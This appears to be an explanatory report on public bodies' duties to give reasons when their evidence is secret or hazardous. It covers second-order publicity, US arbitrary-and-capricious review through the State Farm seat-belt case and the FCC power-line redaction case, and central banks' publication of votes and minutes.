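# Duties to give reasons when unelected bodies set rules, and how they can be met when the evidence is secret or dangerous

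## What a duty to give reasons is, and why it is attached to delegated power

A duty to give reasons requires a public body to state openly why it took a decision, on what evidence and, in some systems, over whose disagreement. Legislatures often place this duty on unelected bodies. A transport regulator decides how a car must protect its occupants in a crash. A committee of central bankers sets an interest rate. An official body may have to set a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which an artificial intelligence (AI) model comes under extra duties or limits. These are all examples of delegated rule-setting, in which a legislature or an executive gives a body the power to make binding rules or thresholds. US agencies issue thousands of rules with the force of law every year, as Stiglitz (2018) notes in *Delegating for Trust*.

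In the United States, Congress, the courts and, for the most part, the President have no legal obligation to explain their decisions, according to Kochan (2026), in *The Declaration of Independence as Kindling the American Culture of Reason-Giving*. Agencies do have such an obligation when they make binding rules. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how federal agencies work, requires them to announce a proposed rule, take comments from those affected and publish a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. Congress chose to impose this duty, which the Constitution does not require for general rules, as Mashaw (2007) explains in *Reasoned Administration*, a comparison of American and European law. The European treaty in force when Mashaw wrote required reasons even for laws that the elected European Parliament adopted jointly with the Council,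 where the member states' ministers sit. Since legislators can be required to give reasons too, the American practice of exempting them but not agencies needs a justification.

### Rationale, evidence and dissent

"Giving reasons" covers three different disclosures, and a body can make any of them without the others. The rationale is the argument that leads from the law's purpose to the rule. The evidence is what supports that argument, and lawyers call the evidence that the decision-maker had before it the record. The dissent is disagreement within the body, and it becomes a published dissent when the body discloses a dissenting member's vote or statement.

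In matters of security, officials often give a reason but withhold the evidence. Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), gives the example of Alberto Gonzales, then US Attorney General, who said that warrantless surveillance had been extremely helpful in protecting the country from terrorist attacks. He said he could not describe any attack it had disrupted because the programme was highly classified, so his listeners could not check the claim. Sagar does not think they can simply disbelieve whatever they cannot check, because democracies authorise state secrecy on the assumption that some information has to stay secret. They need either the evidence or some reason to trust that officials withheld it fairly. The US government's case for invading Iraq in 2003 rested partly on classified information, and its two main claims were false. As Chinen (2009) recalls in *Secrecy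 and Democratic Decisions*, these were that Saddam Hussein's regime was developing weapons of mass destruction and that it was associated with terrorists who had attacked the United States.

A body may be unable to publish evidence because it is classified, hazardous or both. Classified evidence is restricted by a government, under law, to people with a security clearance. Hazardous evidence would, if published, help someone cause the harm that the rule guards against, and it may sit in a university laboratory or a company's files without being classified. In either case, the body need not withhold everything. It can redact a document, removing specific passages and publishing the rest. It can write a gist, a summary of the secret evidence full enough for the affected party to answer it. Or it can show the material to a cleared reviewer, a person or institution outside the body who is allowed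 to see it and report on it.

### Why reasons might make delegated power legitimate

Most arguments for the duty rely on the word "legitimacy", which has two senses. In the first, which Chinen uses, a body is legitimate if it has a right to rule, so that people are morally obliged to obey its decisions or at least respect them. In the second, a body is legitimate if people in fact accept it. A body can easily have one kind of legitimacy without the other. For example, people may accept a regulator that invents its evidence and disbelieve one that is scrupulous. Moral argument can address whether a body has a right to rule, but finding out whether people accept it takes surveys and experiments.

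Mashaw's case for giving reasons is mainly about the right to rule. He thinks agencies' links to the elected politicians who create, fund and staff them are a weak basis for their authority. He calls this electoral connection "notoriously thin", because administrators have wide discretion and nobody can realistically describe their use of it as the will of the people's representatives. Following the sociologist Max Weber, he argues that people accept officials' authority because they believe officials have specialised knowledge, and the only evidence that officials have used that knowledge is the explanation they give. He then adds a moral argument that a person under unreasoned power is "a mere object of the law or political power". Giving her reasons treats her as someone able to judge what officials do. She may dislike a rule and still recognise it as a plausible piece of rational collective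 action, which she cannot do with a bare order.

If Mashaw is right, the duty holds whether or not a court will ever read the reasons. He complains that American and European lawyers treat it as an accessory to other rights. One result is that the people a regulation would protect, who often cannot get a hearing or sue when an agency declines to act, have no right to an explanation either. Where judges cannot enforce the duty, he would use codes of conduct, auditors and ombudsmen to promote it. His argument is less helpful on how much officials must disclose, and he acknowledges that how demanding the standard should be is open to dispute. Officials who keep their evidence secret but explain their argument have given some reasons, and his principle alone does not settle whether those are enough.

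Stiglitz argues that self-interested legislators delegate power because voters do not trust them, suspecting that special-interest money shapes their choices. The usual explanation is that legislators need expertise, but Congress could hire more experts of its own, or keep the agencies as advisers and write the rules itself. It largely did so in 1933 when it separated commercial from investment banking, a question it handed to agencies in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Stack's *Putting Agency Reason-Giving to the Test*, a commentary on the book in which Stiglitz developed the theory, explains how delegation addresses the distrust. Voters cannot tell whether a detailed rule serves them or a lobby, but they can judge a broad objective. The legislature therefore enacts the objective and leaves the details to a body that must work more openly and explain itself. Judicial review makes the promise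 of rational decisions credible, since a court can set aside the work of an agency that breaks it. Legislators also benefit, because voters become somewhat less suspicious of them.

On this account, the constraints on agencies are part of the reason for delegating power to them, whereas most lawyers see those constraints only as a remedy for the dangers of delegation. The account also implies that reasons no outsider can check should create little trust. Secret evidence is therefore a more serious problem for Stiglitz's argument than for Mashaw's, which is about what officials owe people rather than what people will believe.

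The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer pointed out in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that giving a reason for one decision affects later ones, because a reason is normally broader than the decision it supports. Suppose a council sets a limit of 30 kilometres an hour on one street and explains that children cross there on the way to school. The explanation covers every street where children cross on the way to school, so the council must now lower the limit on those streets too or say why they differ. In Stack's summary of Schauer, giving a reason implies a prima facie commitment to act within its scope. Though provisional, this commitment helps people predict what the body will do next. Kochan adds that it lets them check later conduct against the stated reason and see whether the body treats like cases alike. It is less certain whether stated reasons actually bind officials who have discretion.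 Stack notes that Stiglitz's experiments tested other effects of reason-giving, but not this one.

Courts mostly rely on a simpler argument, that reasons let other people check the work. A judge cannot say whether an agency acted arbitrarily without knowing the basis on which it acted. Reasons help legislators too, because if officials must explain themselves to the people they regulate, those with a grievance will find the errors and report them, which is less work than having a committee look for them. The duty also gives force to public comments, since an agency that must explain its rule has to deal with the main objections to it. In *Heylens* (1987), a case about the free movement of workers, the European Court of Justice held that a worker must learn the reasons for a refusal both so that a court can review them and so that he can decide, knowing the facts, whether it is worth going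 to court. Mashaw regards all this as true but secondary. The argument is also limited because checking depends on access. A judge or critic who has the rationale but not the record can do little more than look for contradictions in the rationale.

### Rationalisation, delay and lost candour

Officials may decide on one ground and publish another. In *Overton Park* (1971), a US Secretary of Transportation approved the location of a highway without stating his reasons, then defended the choice with affidavits written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court dismissed these as "post hoc" rationalisations. Requiring reasons at the time of the decision stops officials from inventing them afterwards, but they can still publish a well-drafted pretext, and American judges will not normally inquire into what officials were really thinking if they gave reasons at the time. Schauer's point partly answers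 this problem, because a body is still committed to an insincere reason it gives, and outsiders can compare that reason with the record.

Giving reasons also takes time. Justice Thurgood Marshall answered this objection in his dissent in a 1972 case about a public employee without tenure, writing that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist." That is persuasive for a letter to one person, but less so for a rule that covers an industry, where every affected firm may send in objections. Mashaw concedes that courts' demands for ever more reasons can seriously impede regulation, but he attributes much of the expense to formal hearings and litigation and thinks that giving reasons need not be expensive in itself. As a practical compromise, the European code of good administrative behaviour lets officials send a standard statement when a decision affects many people in a similar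 way, but requires them to explain in detail to anyone who asks.

The remaining worry is that openness makes officials less candid. Chinen cites the philosopher Sissela Bok's view that premature openness can stifle deliberation. A committee member might keep a half-formed doubt to herself if a newspaper could print it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) mentions the possibility that civil servants who know that citizens may request their documents will talk instead of writing, in which case a disclosure rule produces a thinner record than secrecy did. This objection is strongest against publishing dissent and weakest against publishing data. How much candour is lost is an empirical question, and the best-known evidence comes from central banks.

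### Justifying the secrecy in public

A body may accept all of these burdens and still face a case in which publishing the evidence would defeat the rule. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1999 that citizens cannot assess some policies because "the act of evaluating defeats the policy or undermines the process" (quoted in Chinen). His solution is second-order publicity, which means publicly justifying the rule of secrecy rather than publishing the secret.

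For example, if the police announced the date of a raid on the local mafia, everyone they wanted would hide that day (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But the police can say openly that they carry out surprise raids and explain why surprise is necessary, so voters can object to the practice without knowing any dates. Once the raid is over, the date is harmless, and people can ask whether the police chose well. Under a criterion that Thompson and Amy Gutmann drew from this idea, which Sagar quotes, officials may keep the details of a policy secret, but not the policy itself or the fact that they are withholding details. Citizens should be able to judge the policy beforehand and review the details afterwards. In the terms of *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010), this allows shallow secrets, where the public knows that officials are denying it particular information, but not deep ones, where the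 public does not know that there is anything to ask about.

According to Mokrosinska's *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), Thompson also allowed that secrecy is justified when it is necessary. Necessity alone is a dangerous justification. An essay on the Blog of the APA (2026) finds it problematic to defend the deep secrecy around the Manhattan Project on the grounds that national survival outweighed the loss of democratic accountability. Second-order publicity at least gives the public a say in that trade-off. Mokrosinska goes further and denies that openness and secrecy are opposed in principle. Citizens delegate power to representatives, and in her view the relationship that entitles citizens to an account also gives representatives the authority to withhold some things.

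The first serious difficulty is how generally to phrase the rule that the public gets to judge. Publishing a rule that includes the date of the raid would be self-defeating, but a rule saying only that officials may keep secrets for legitimate purposes excludes almost nothing. The encyclopedia entry finds no principled way to fix the right level. The second difficulty, raised by Sagar, is who decides. Only the people who hold a secret can say how much harm disclosure would do, so relying on their estimate is "like asking the suspect to provide the evidence". Explaining the secrecy can itself reveal sensitive information, which is why American agencies sometimes refuse even to confirm that a document exists. Officials under pressure can also retreat into generalities. When Sagar wrote in 2007, the US government had for half a century been refusing requests for even the most general information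 about its intelligence budget, saying that disclosure would expose "sources and methods".

The body that keeps the secret will find it hard to answer Sagar's objection. The objection makes the position of outsiders as important as the quality of the published explanation.

### Five questions for any rule-setting body

These arguments suggest five questions to ask any body that sets rules under delegated power, whether for seat belts or AI models.

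1. **What exactly is the rule?** People cannot assess reasons for a rule whose content they do not know, and in some fields the content is itself secret.
2. **On what evidence does it rest?** The body may answer with the full record, a redacted version, a gist, or a bare assurance that evidence exists.
3. **Why this line and not another?** Evidence that something is dangerous seldom picks out a particular number. Someone has chosen how much risk to accept, and it is here that Schauer's kind of commitment arises, because an explanation of one line says something about where the next should go.
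4. **Who disagreed?** A split vote tells outsiders that the evidence allowed more than one conclusion. Silence is ambiguous, since it may mean agreement or a practice of not publishing dissent.
5. **Who outside the body has seen what it withholds?** It may be a court, a parliamentary committee or a cleared reviewer. If it is nobody, the public has only the body's own word, both for the evidence and for the need to hide it.

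## The seat-belt case and arbitrary-and-capricious review in the United States

People who object to a US agency's rule can ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". The phrase comes from section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not define it. Courts now ask whether the agency gave a reasoned explanation, and this arbitrary-and-capricious review is the main way they enforce US agencies' duty to give reasons. Judges take their test from the Supreme Court's decision in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), a dispute about seat belts and airbags.

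### Why the agency dropped its rule

In 1966 Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to set safety standards for cars, and the Secretary delegated the task to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Standard 208, which the Department of Transportation issued in 1967, at first required only ordinary seat belts, but too few people wore them. The department therefore turned to passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part. The two types were the airbag and the automatic seat belt, which stays attached to the car door and closes around the passenger.

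Over the next 14 years Standard 208 went through about 60 rule-making notices. The department proposed passive restraints in 1969, and by 1972 it had decided to require them in the front seats of all cars built after August 1975. Until then, carmakers could instead fit an ignition interlock, which stopped the car from starting until people fastened their belts. Drivers disliked the interlock so much that Congress banned standards of that kind in 1974. In 1976 Secretary William Coleman suspended the passive-restraint requirement because he expected the public to resist. His successor, Brock Adams, reinstated it within months of taking office, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year and extending to all cars by 1984. NHTSA estimated in 1977 that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

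Carmakers could choose which device to install. NHTSA had assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags and 40% automatic belts, but by 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars. Owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them that way. A detached belt protects nobody until someone reconnects it, which takes the same small effort that people were already failing to make with ordinary belts.

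NHTSA rescinded the requirement in October 1981. It said it could no longer predict a significant safety benefit, and that it would be unreasonable to impose a cost of about $1 billion for such a doubtful benefit. It also feared that drivers would see the rule as a waste of money and turn against later safety measures. State Farm, an insurance company, and an association of other insurers challenged the rescission in court.

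### How the justices divided

All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed to explain why it did not require airbags. The agency argued that people would detach their belts, but this was no objection to airbags, and the agency had reaffirmed in the same proceeding that airbags worked. The logical response was to stop accepting detachable belts and require airbags, or at least to explain why not. The agency's statement contained "not one sentence" on that option. The Court did not expect an agency to discuss every conceivable alternative, but airbags were already part of the standard NHTSA was revoking.

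The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. NHTSA had surveys in which belt use in Volkswagen Rabbits was 34% with manual belts and 84% with automatic ones. In 1978 and 1979 Chevrolet Chevettes, it was 34% and 72%. NHTSA declined to generalise from these surveys because the cars had interlocks and their buyers were not typical. General Motors dropped the interlock from the 1980 Chevettes, and use was still 70% with automatic belts, compared with 31% with manual ones, but those buyers may also have been atypical. The Court held that NHTSA was entitled to judge how far the surveys applied to other drivers.

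The majority objected to NHTSA going from saying that the surveys were inconclusive to saying that it could not predict even a five-point rise in belt use. (The appeals court had put the rise needed to justify the cost at 13 points.) Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, pointed out that between 20% and 50% of motorists wore belts some of the time. If one of them reconnected an automatic belt, it would work on every later trip until someone detached it. Inertia would then favour belt use, and NHTSA's own research had found that inertia was an important reason people did not wear belts. White accepted that an agency may repeal a rule because its benefits are seriously uncertain, but said that it must explain the evidence it has and cannot merely recite "substantial uncertainty".

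Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, thought the explanation "by no means a model" but adequate. He wrote that the agency's change of view "seems to be related to the election of a new President" and saw nothing wrong with that. He reasoned that one administration may worry more than another about public resistance or uncertain benefits, and that an election is "a perfectly reasonable basis for an executive agency's reappraisal" of its rules, as long as the agency stays within the limits Congress has set. White's majority agreed that agencies may change their minds, with or without a change in circumstances, but required a reasoned analysis when they do. The two sides were closer than the vote suggests. Rehnquist allowed an election to affect how officials weigh doubtful evidence, but he did not accept it as a substitute for an explanation, which is why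 he joined the others on airbags.

The ruling left NHTSA free to rescind the standard again with better reasons. Instead, according to a timeline from LSU Law, Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a rule in 1984 requiring automatic belts or airbags in all cars after 1989 unless state belt laws came to cover two-thirds of the population. Carmakers had to start phasing in the restraints in September 1986, according to a later Justice Department brief.

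### The test

White's opinion turned these criticisms into a general test. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Its rule will normally fail if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem", or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to be explained by a difference of view or by the agency's expertise. Judges may not replace the agency's judgement with their own, and should uphold a poorly written explanation if they can follow the reasoning.

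The airbag holding shows what the test requires of an agency when it considers alternatives, and the belt holding shows how the agency must connect the facts to its choice. Of the five questions this report asks about every rule-setting body, the test mainly concerns the evidence and where the body draws the line. It does nothing to reveal disagreement inside the agency. NHTSA acts through a single administrator, so it had no votes to publish, and staff who thought the repeal was a mistake had no official way to say so in the rule.

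### Reasons given in time, and honestly

In the Supreme Court, the carmakers' lawyers argued that airbags might be difficult to fit in small cars and that the public might dislike them. The justices refused to consider these arguments because NHTSA had not made them itself. They were applying a rule from two cases about the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), both called *SEC v. Chenery*. *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, by the law professor Bolinder (2026), recounts both cases. In 1943 the Court refused to uphold an SEC order that rested on a mistaken reading of the law on fiduciary duties, but it suggested that the SEC might have had the power to act on another ground. The SEC then defended its action on that ground, and in 1947 the Court upheld the action.

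The *Chenery* rule serves a purpose even though the SEC won in the end. Congress gave the decision to the commissioners, not to their lawyers, who can choose reasons to suit the objections that opponents have already made. The rule also makes a thin public explanation risky, because the agency cannot add to it once someone sues.

An agency can comply with *Chenery* and still be insincere. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court considered a plan to ask about citizenship in the census. The majority held that the decision was "reasonable and reasonably explained", but struck it down because the explanation was a pretext. The head of the department had made up his mind before his officials looked into the data, and the majority found that his stated reason did not match his real one. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that additional unstated reasons do not make a decision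 arbitrary. He suggested that the ruling might prove "a ticket good for this day and this train only". Bolinder agrees with Thomas and says that the case has so far been a one-off.

Some rule against pretext seems necessary if the duty to give reasons is to test more than how well an agency drafts them, but such a rule is hard to apply. Nearly every important regulation has a political motive, as Rehnquist pointed out about the seat belts, and officials with such a motive may still sincerely believe the official reason. To prove pretext, challengers need evidence of what officials were actually thinking, which few will ever have. Bolinder and Thomas both complain that the Court had to go beyond the ordinary record to find it.

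### Data that outsiders can check

Critics can still make little use of an honest explanation if they cannot see the evidence for it. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit) ruled that agencies should not make rules on data that to a "critical degree, is known only to the agency". Agencies must publish the technical studies they rely on in time for public comment. The people a rule affects may know the subject better than the judges do, and their criticisms become part of the record on which the court later decides.

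The D.C. Circuit's *American Radio Relay League, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008) applied this rule to an agency that had published its studies with passages blacked out. The case concerned broadband internet carried over power lines. The equipment leaks radio energy at frequencies between 1.7 and 80 megahertz, which amateur radio operators share with aircraft navigation, ships, the emergency services and others. In October 2004 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules that allowed the technology subject to emission limits. Broadband operators had to be able to reduce power on a given frequency and, if necessary, shut down part of the system remotely. The FCC accepted that some harmful interference might occur but called the risk low, and said the benefits of broadband justified "a small and manageable degree of interference risk".

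The FCC based that judgement partly on its own field tests. After the agency announced its inquiry, the American Radio Relay League (ARRL), the national association for amateur radio, requested the FCC's studies under the Freedom of Information Act. The FCC released one document and withheld the rest. It added five staff studies to the record in December 2004, when the rule was already final. Two measured emissions from particular companies' systems, and three covered trial areas in New York, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. The FCC had removed passages that it described as "preliminary or partial results or staff opinions", and said it had not relied on them.

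The FCC had left some of the headings visible. One was "New Information Arguing for Caution on HF BPL", which refers to broadband over power lines in the high-frequency band, used by many amateur radio operators. The page below it was blank. The FCC offered to let the three judges read the missing text in private, a procedure courts sometimes use for far more sensitive material. They found summaries of test data, scientific recommendations and conclusions about the studies' methods.

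Judge Judith Rogers, writing for the court, held that the FCC could not rely on a study and hide the parts that might count against it. The FCC was free to reject its engineers' advice, but it had to let the public see and comment on that advice. The privilege for officials' internal deliberations did not justify the secrecy, because it covers opinions on policy and not scientific findings, and the FCC had in any case used the studies publicly to justify its rule. The League also had to show that the secrecy had harmed it, which it did by pointing to the headings and explaining that it could have commented usefully on the missing text.

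Rogers called the holding narrow. The FCC had chosen to rely on the studies and had not claimed that publishing them in full would endanger any other confidential interest. The court therefore did not have to decide what should happen when the withheld pages contain military secrets or instructions for an attack. Congress has exempted military and foreign affairs functions from the notice-and-comment procedure.

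Judge David Tatel agreed with Rogers and added that Section 706 tells courts to review "the whole record", which he thought they could not do if the agency had edited it. If an agency could remove from a study whatever weakened its case, it could avoid answering contrary evidence. He conceded that officials could still keep a study out of the record by not relying on it. Because of this loophole, an agency with a report that only partly supports its rule may do better to ignore the report than to cite the helpful parts, though it must then justify the rule with its remaining evidence.

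### The choice of a number

The court also rejected the FCC's explanation for its extrapolation factor, the rate at which a signal is assumed to weaken with distance from the power line. The emission limit applies at a set distance from the line, but engineers may take readings closer in and use the factor to calculate the signal at that distance. The FCC used 40 decibels per decade, where a decade is a tenfold increase in distance. The League argued for 20.

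A fall of 40 decibels divides field strength by 100, and a fall of 20 decibels divides it by 10. If an engineer takes a reading at 3 metres and the limit applies at 30 metres, the FCC's factor gives an estimate of a hundredth of the reading. The League's factor gives a tenth, so the same equipment appears to emit ten times as much and might fail. Changing the factor could therefore weaken the limit considerably, even if the limit itself stayed the same.

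The FCC had taken its factor from a general 1989 rule that adopted it only until someone developed a suitable way of measuring. A 2004 study by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another federal agency, reported that signals from power-line systems did not weaken at that rate. The League then submitted three British studies from 2005 that suggested a figure nearer 20. The FCC replied that nobody had submitted new information that made "a convincing argument" for a change. Rogers held that this bare conclusion was not a reasoned explanation. The FCC could keep its number, but it had to show that it had seriously considered the British studies.

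Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, disagreed. He thought that the evidence was conflicting, that the FCC had said so, and that it was sensible to keep the existing factor until there was more conclusive evidence. "A short explanation can be a reasoned explanation", he wrote. He also counted the other agency's data as support for the FCC, whereas Rogers thought its published study weighed against the FCC and noted that its later computer modelling was not in the record. The disagreement supports Kavanaugh's complaint that the *State Farm* test is sometimes "more Rorschach than rule of law". Yet Rogers had the stronger argument on this point. If the FCC had written two paragraphs on why the British results did not apply to American power lines, she would have had little to object to.

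### Kavanaugh's objection to *Portland Cement*

Kavanaugh voted with his colleagues on the redacted studies only because precedent bound him. He thought *Portland Cement* conflicted with the text of the Administrative Procedure Act, since section 553, which sets out the notice-and-comment procedure, does not mention releasing studies. The Supreme Court had said in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) that section 553 sets the maximum procedure courts may impose on rule-makers, and he concluded that the D.C. Circuit had been exceeding it ever since.

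Rogers answered that the procedures in *Vermont Yankee* had no basis in any statute, whereas she was enforcing the statutory right to comment. Kavanaugh is right that the words are absent from the Act, but the right to comment would be worth much less without some disclosure, as Rogers argued, because people cannot usefully comment on evidence they have not seen. The choice between them depends on whether judges should read a procedural statute for its purpose or stop at its text. Tatel's argument is harder for Kavanaugh to answer on textual grounds, because the words "the whole record" do appear in the Act.

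### What the duty costs in time

Kavanaugh complained more broadly that decades of such rulings had turned a simple and speedy procedure into a "laborious, seemingly never-ending process" that kept agencies from responding to new problems. He cited no measurements of how much time the rulings had added.

His own case did drag on after the court ruled in April 2008. The FCC released the missing passages in May 2009, after the League had filed another information request, as ARRL (2009) reported. In July, the FCC (2009) added more staff material to the record and explained why it preferred 40 decibels. More than two years later, the FCC (2011) issued its next order, which it presented as its response to the court's directions. The League then asked for reconsideration, and five years after the ruling the agency concluded in *Broadband Over Power Lines* (FCC, 2013) that its earlier decisions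 had struck an appropriate balance.

The challenged rules stayed in force throughout these years, as CommLawBlog's *Court Questions BPL Rules* (2008) noted when the case went back to the agency, so the power-line companies could keep operating and lost less than one might expect. Some investors may still have hesitated while the rules were open to change. The League did not gain much either. ARRL's *FCC Tightens BPL Interference Rules*, whose title continues "But Not By Enough", criticised the 2011 order, and the League complained in its petition for reconsideration that the agency had made only "minimal changes". As a party to the dispute, the League was not neutral, but the FCC also described its later decisions largely as a defence of the earlier ones. Through the lawsuit, amateurs obtained the evidence and a proper argument about it, but the rule remained much the same.

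The seat-belt standard took longer still. The department proposed passive restraints in 1969, and carmakers did not have to start installing them until 1986. The lawsuit over the repeal took less than two years of that time, from October 1981 to June 1983. An earlier court ruling had struck down the test procedures for automatic belts, but politicians' decisions caused most of the delay. Congress banned the interlock, Coleman suspended the rule, and a later Secretary, Andrew Lewis, postponed it and proposed its repeal. The case also shows that judicial review can delay deregulation as well as regulation, because the Supreme Court stopped a repeal.

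Neither history shows how much the duty burdens the making of an average rule. The law reports cover only rules that people challenged in court, but agencies may also spend months strengthening explanations for rules that nobody ever challenges. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a federal board's approval of a railway in Utah, offers some evidence of this defensive writing. The board had prepared an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages, and the D.C. Circuit still found it inadequate. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling and complained that opponents of building projects had learned to use such reports to delay or block the projects. But a separate environmental statute governs these reports, so their length is weak evidence about ordinary rules. Kavanaugh's claim is plausible, but testing it would require comparing how long similar rules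 took under lighter and stricter review, and separating the effect of the courts from that of the extra procedures that Congress and presidents have added.

### Where the test stands

The Supreme Court has narrowed *State Farm* in some respects without abandoning it. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), it held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but need not convince judges that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency must give a fuller explanation if its new findings contradict earlier ones or if people have relied on the existing policy. The Court also distinguished evidence that an agency neglected to gather from evidence that nobody could obtain, which it said judges cannot demand.

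*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) shows that the test can still block a major regulation, at least temporarily. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had rejected more than 20 states' plans for controlling ozone and imposed a single federal plan. Courts then put some of those rejections on hold, so fewer states would be taking part. Commenters had asked whether the plan's cost calculations would still make sense with fewer states. The EPA said that the rest of the plan would survive if some states dropped out, but the majority found that it had never explained why, writing that "awareness is not itself an explanation". The majority blocked the plan while the litigation continued. Justice Amy Coney Barrett argued in dissent that the cost standards did not depend on how many states took part, and that the agency should not lose for failing to answer a minor point among thousands of comments. In her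 view, the majority had made it much easier to prove that an agency "entirely failed to consider" an issue.

The next day, in *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent under which judges had deferred to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear statutes. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, and use *State Farm* to review how the agency exercises any discretion the law leaves it. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), which involved the Food and Drug Administration, a unanimous Court again relied on the duty to explain a change of position, according to Pierce's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*. In *Seven County*, decided the same year, the Court stressed deference instead. The justices evidently still accept the test but differ over how strictly to apply it.

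### Two proposals for its future

Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, thinks the Supreme Court could easily overrule *State Farm* but strongly hopes it will not. The six justices appointed by Republican presidents describe themselves as textualists, and he finds Kavanaugh's criticism of *Portland Cement* just as persuasive against *State Farm*. He says that when Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946, the Supreme Court had last defined "arbitrary and capricious" in a 1935 case, in which it required no findings or explanation and accepted a lawyer's suggestion of why the agency might have acted.

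Pierce wants to keep a strict test for practical reasons. Congress can no longer pass bipartisan laws, so presidents make policy through agencies or by direct order, and each new president tries to reverse what the last one did. He cites a count showing that government lawyers used to change the government's position before the Supreme Court after a change of administration about once every two years, but recently did so as many as 20 times in three years. He believes the country could do well under either party's policies but not if it swings between them every four or eight years. He would therefore have courts allow large changes only when the government can support them with reasons and evidence, and he would apply the same duty to the President.

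Bolinder, who argued the *Loper Bright* case in the D.C. Circuit before he became a professor, would keep the *State Farm* test but apply it very lightly, so that courts would overturn a decision only if it had no explanation or no rational basis. He agrees with the ruling on airbags but sides with Rehnquist on detachable belts, and sums up the case as "right test; wrong result". Like Pierce, he relies on history, but he gives a different account of it. His main example is a 1936 opinion in which Justice Benjamin Cardozo said that judges should intervene only against a decision made on a "whim", then worked through each of the challengers' objections to see whether the agency had acted rationally. On that evidence, judges before 1946 were deferential but still expected reasons.

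Bolinder's account weakens Pierce's prediction. Cardozo's opinion came a year after the case that Pierce treats as settling the question. The first *Chenery* ruling, from 1943, also predates the Act. It is hard to reconcile with letting lawyers invent an agency's reasons, although it concerned an order against particular parties and not a general rule. A textualist could reasonably conclude that by 1946 "arbitrary" already included a failure to explain.

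The two professors disagree most about elections. Pierce wants courts to slow down a new administration, while Bolinder thinks voters are entitled to the change they chose. The main difficulty for Pierce is that judges may be polarised too. Bolinder cites a 2007 analysis in which Cass Sunstein and Thomas Miles found that judges appointed by Democrats were far more likely to uphold liberal agency decisions than conservative ones, and that Republican appointees did the opposite. If that pattern holds, strict review will restrain whichever party has appointed fewer of the judges. But light review removes much of the pressure on a new administration to look at the evidence before it reverses a rule.

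The practical difference may be smaller than either Bolinder or Pierce implies. In a 2016 survey that Bolinder also cites, Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule counted 64 arbitrary-and-capricious challenges that the Supreme Court had decided since the term of *State Farm*. Agencies lost 13% of them, mostly when they had refused to act or ignored factors the statute required them to consider. Both Bolinder and Pierce would rule against an agency that, like NHTSA, said nothing about an obvious alternative.

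*Portland Cement* looks more vulnerable than *State Farm* because it depends on a reading of section 553 that one sitting justice has rejected. Without *Portland Cement*, an agency could publish its argument and withhold its studies from commenters. If Tatel was right about section 706, the agency would still have to give the studies to a court if someone sued. But under *State Farm*, judges should be most hesitant to interfere on technical questions, and in the power-line case radio amateurs were the ones who knew what to look for in the missing pages.

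## Central bank votes, minutes and transcripts

Central banks are better than the seat-belt case for studying what happens when a body discloses its internal disagreements, because most of them set interest rates by committee, while a single administrator repealed the seat-belt standard. Some central banks publish how each member voted, and a few publish what each member said. The dates when they began doing so are known, so economists can compare how members behaved before and after.

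This openness is recent. In *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, Warsh (2014) recalls that Montagu Norman, who ran the Bank from 1920 to 1944, reputedly said "never explain, never excuse". Governments later gave central banks more independence, and politicians and voters wanted officials to account for how they used it. The Bank of England now publishes its members' votes with each decision but keeps their freest discussion private. The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) publishes a nearly complete transcript after five years.

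### Named votes at the Bank of England

The British government handed control of interest rates to the Bank of England in 1997. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) sets them. Five of its nine members are Bank officials, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, appoints the other four from outside the Bank. Each member has one vote. Under the *Bank of England Act 1998*, the published minutes must record "the voting preference of the members who took part in the vote". The Act originally gave the Bank six weeks to publish the minutes, but now requires it to publish them as soon as reasonably practicable.

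The duty to disclose votes does not extend to every remark. The minutes are an agreed account of the discussion. The Bank of England (2016) explained that members send written comments on a first draft, then meet to go through it line by line until everyone is content.

The Act also lets the MPC withhold the minutes of a decision to intervene in financial markets for as long as publication would be likely to frustrate the intervention. Parliament has in effect written second-order publicity into the statute, since anyone can read the rule that allows the delay and the minutes are published later. A delay is enough because a market intervention, like a police raid, soon stops being sensitive.

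In March 2014 the Bank confirmed to a parliamentary committee that it recorded MPC meetings to help write the minutes and then deleted the recordings. Its Governor, Mark Carney, asked Kevin Warsh, a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011, to review the Bank's practices. At the time the Bank normally announced a decision without explaining it, and released the minutes and votes about two weeks later. When the MPC left policy unchanged, it issued a statement less than 5% of the time. Members who gave speeches before the minutes came out had to be vague about their own views.

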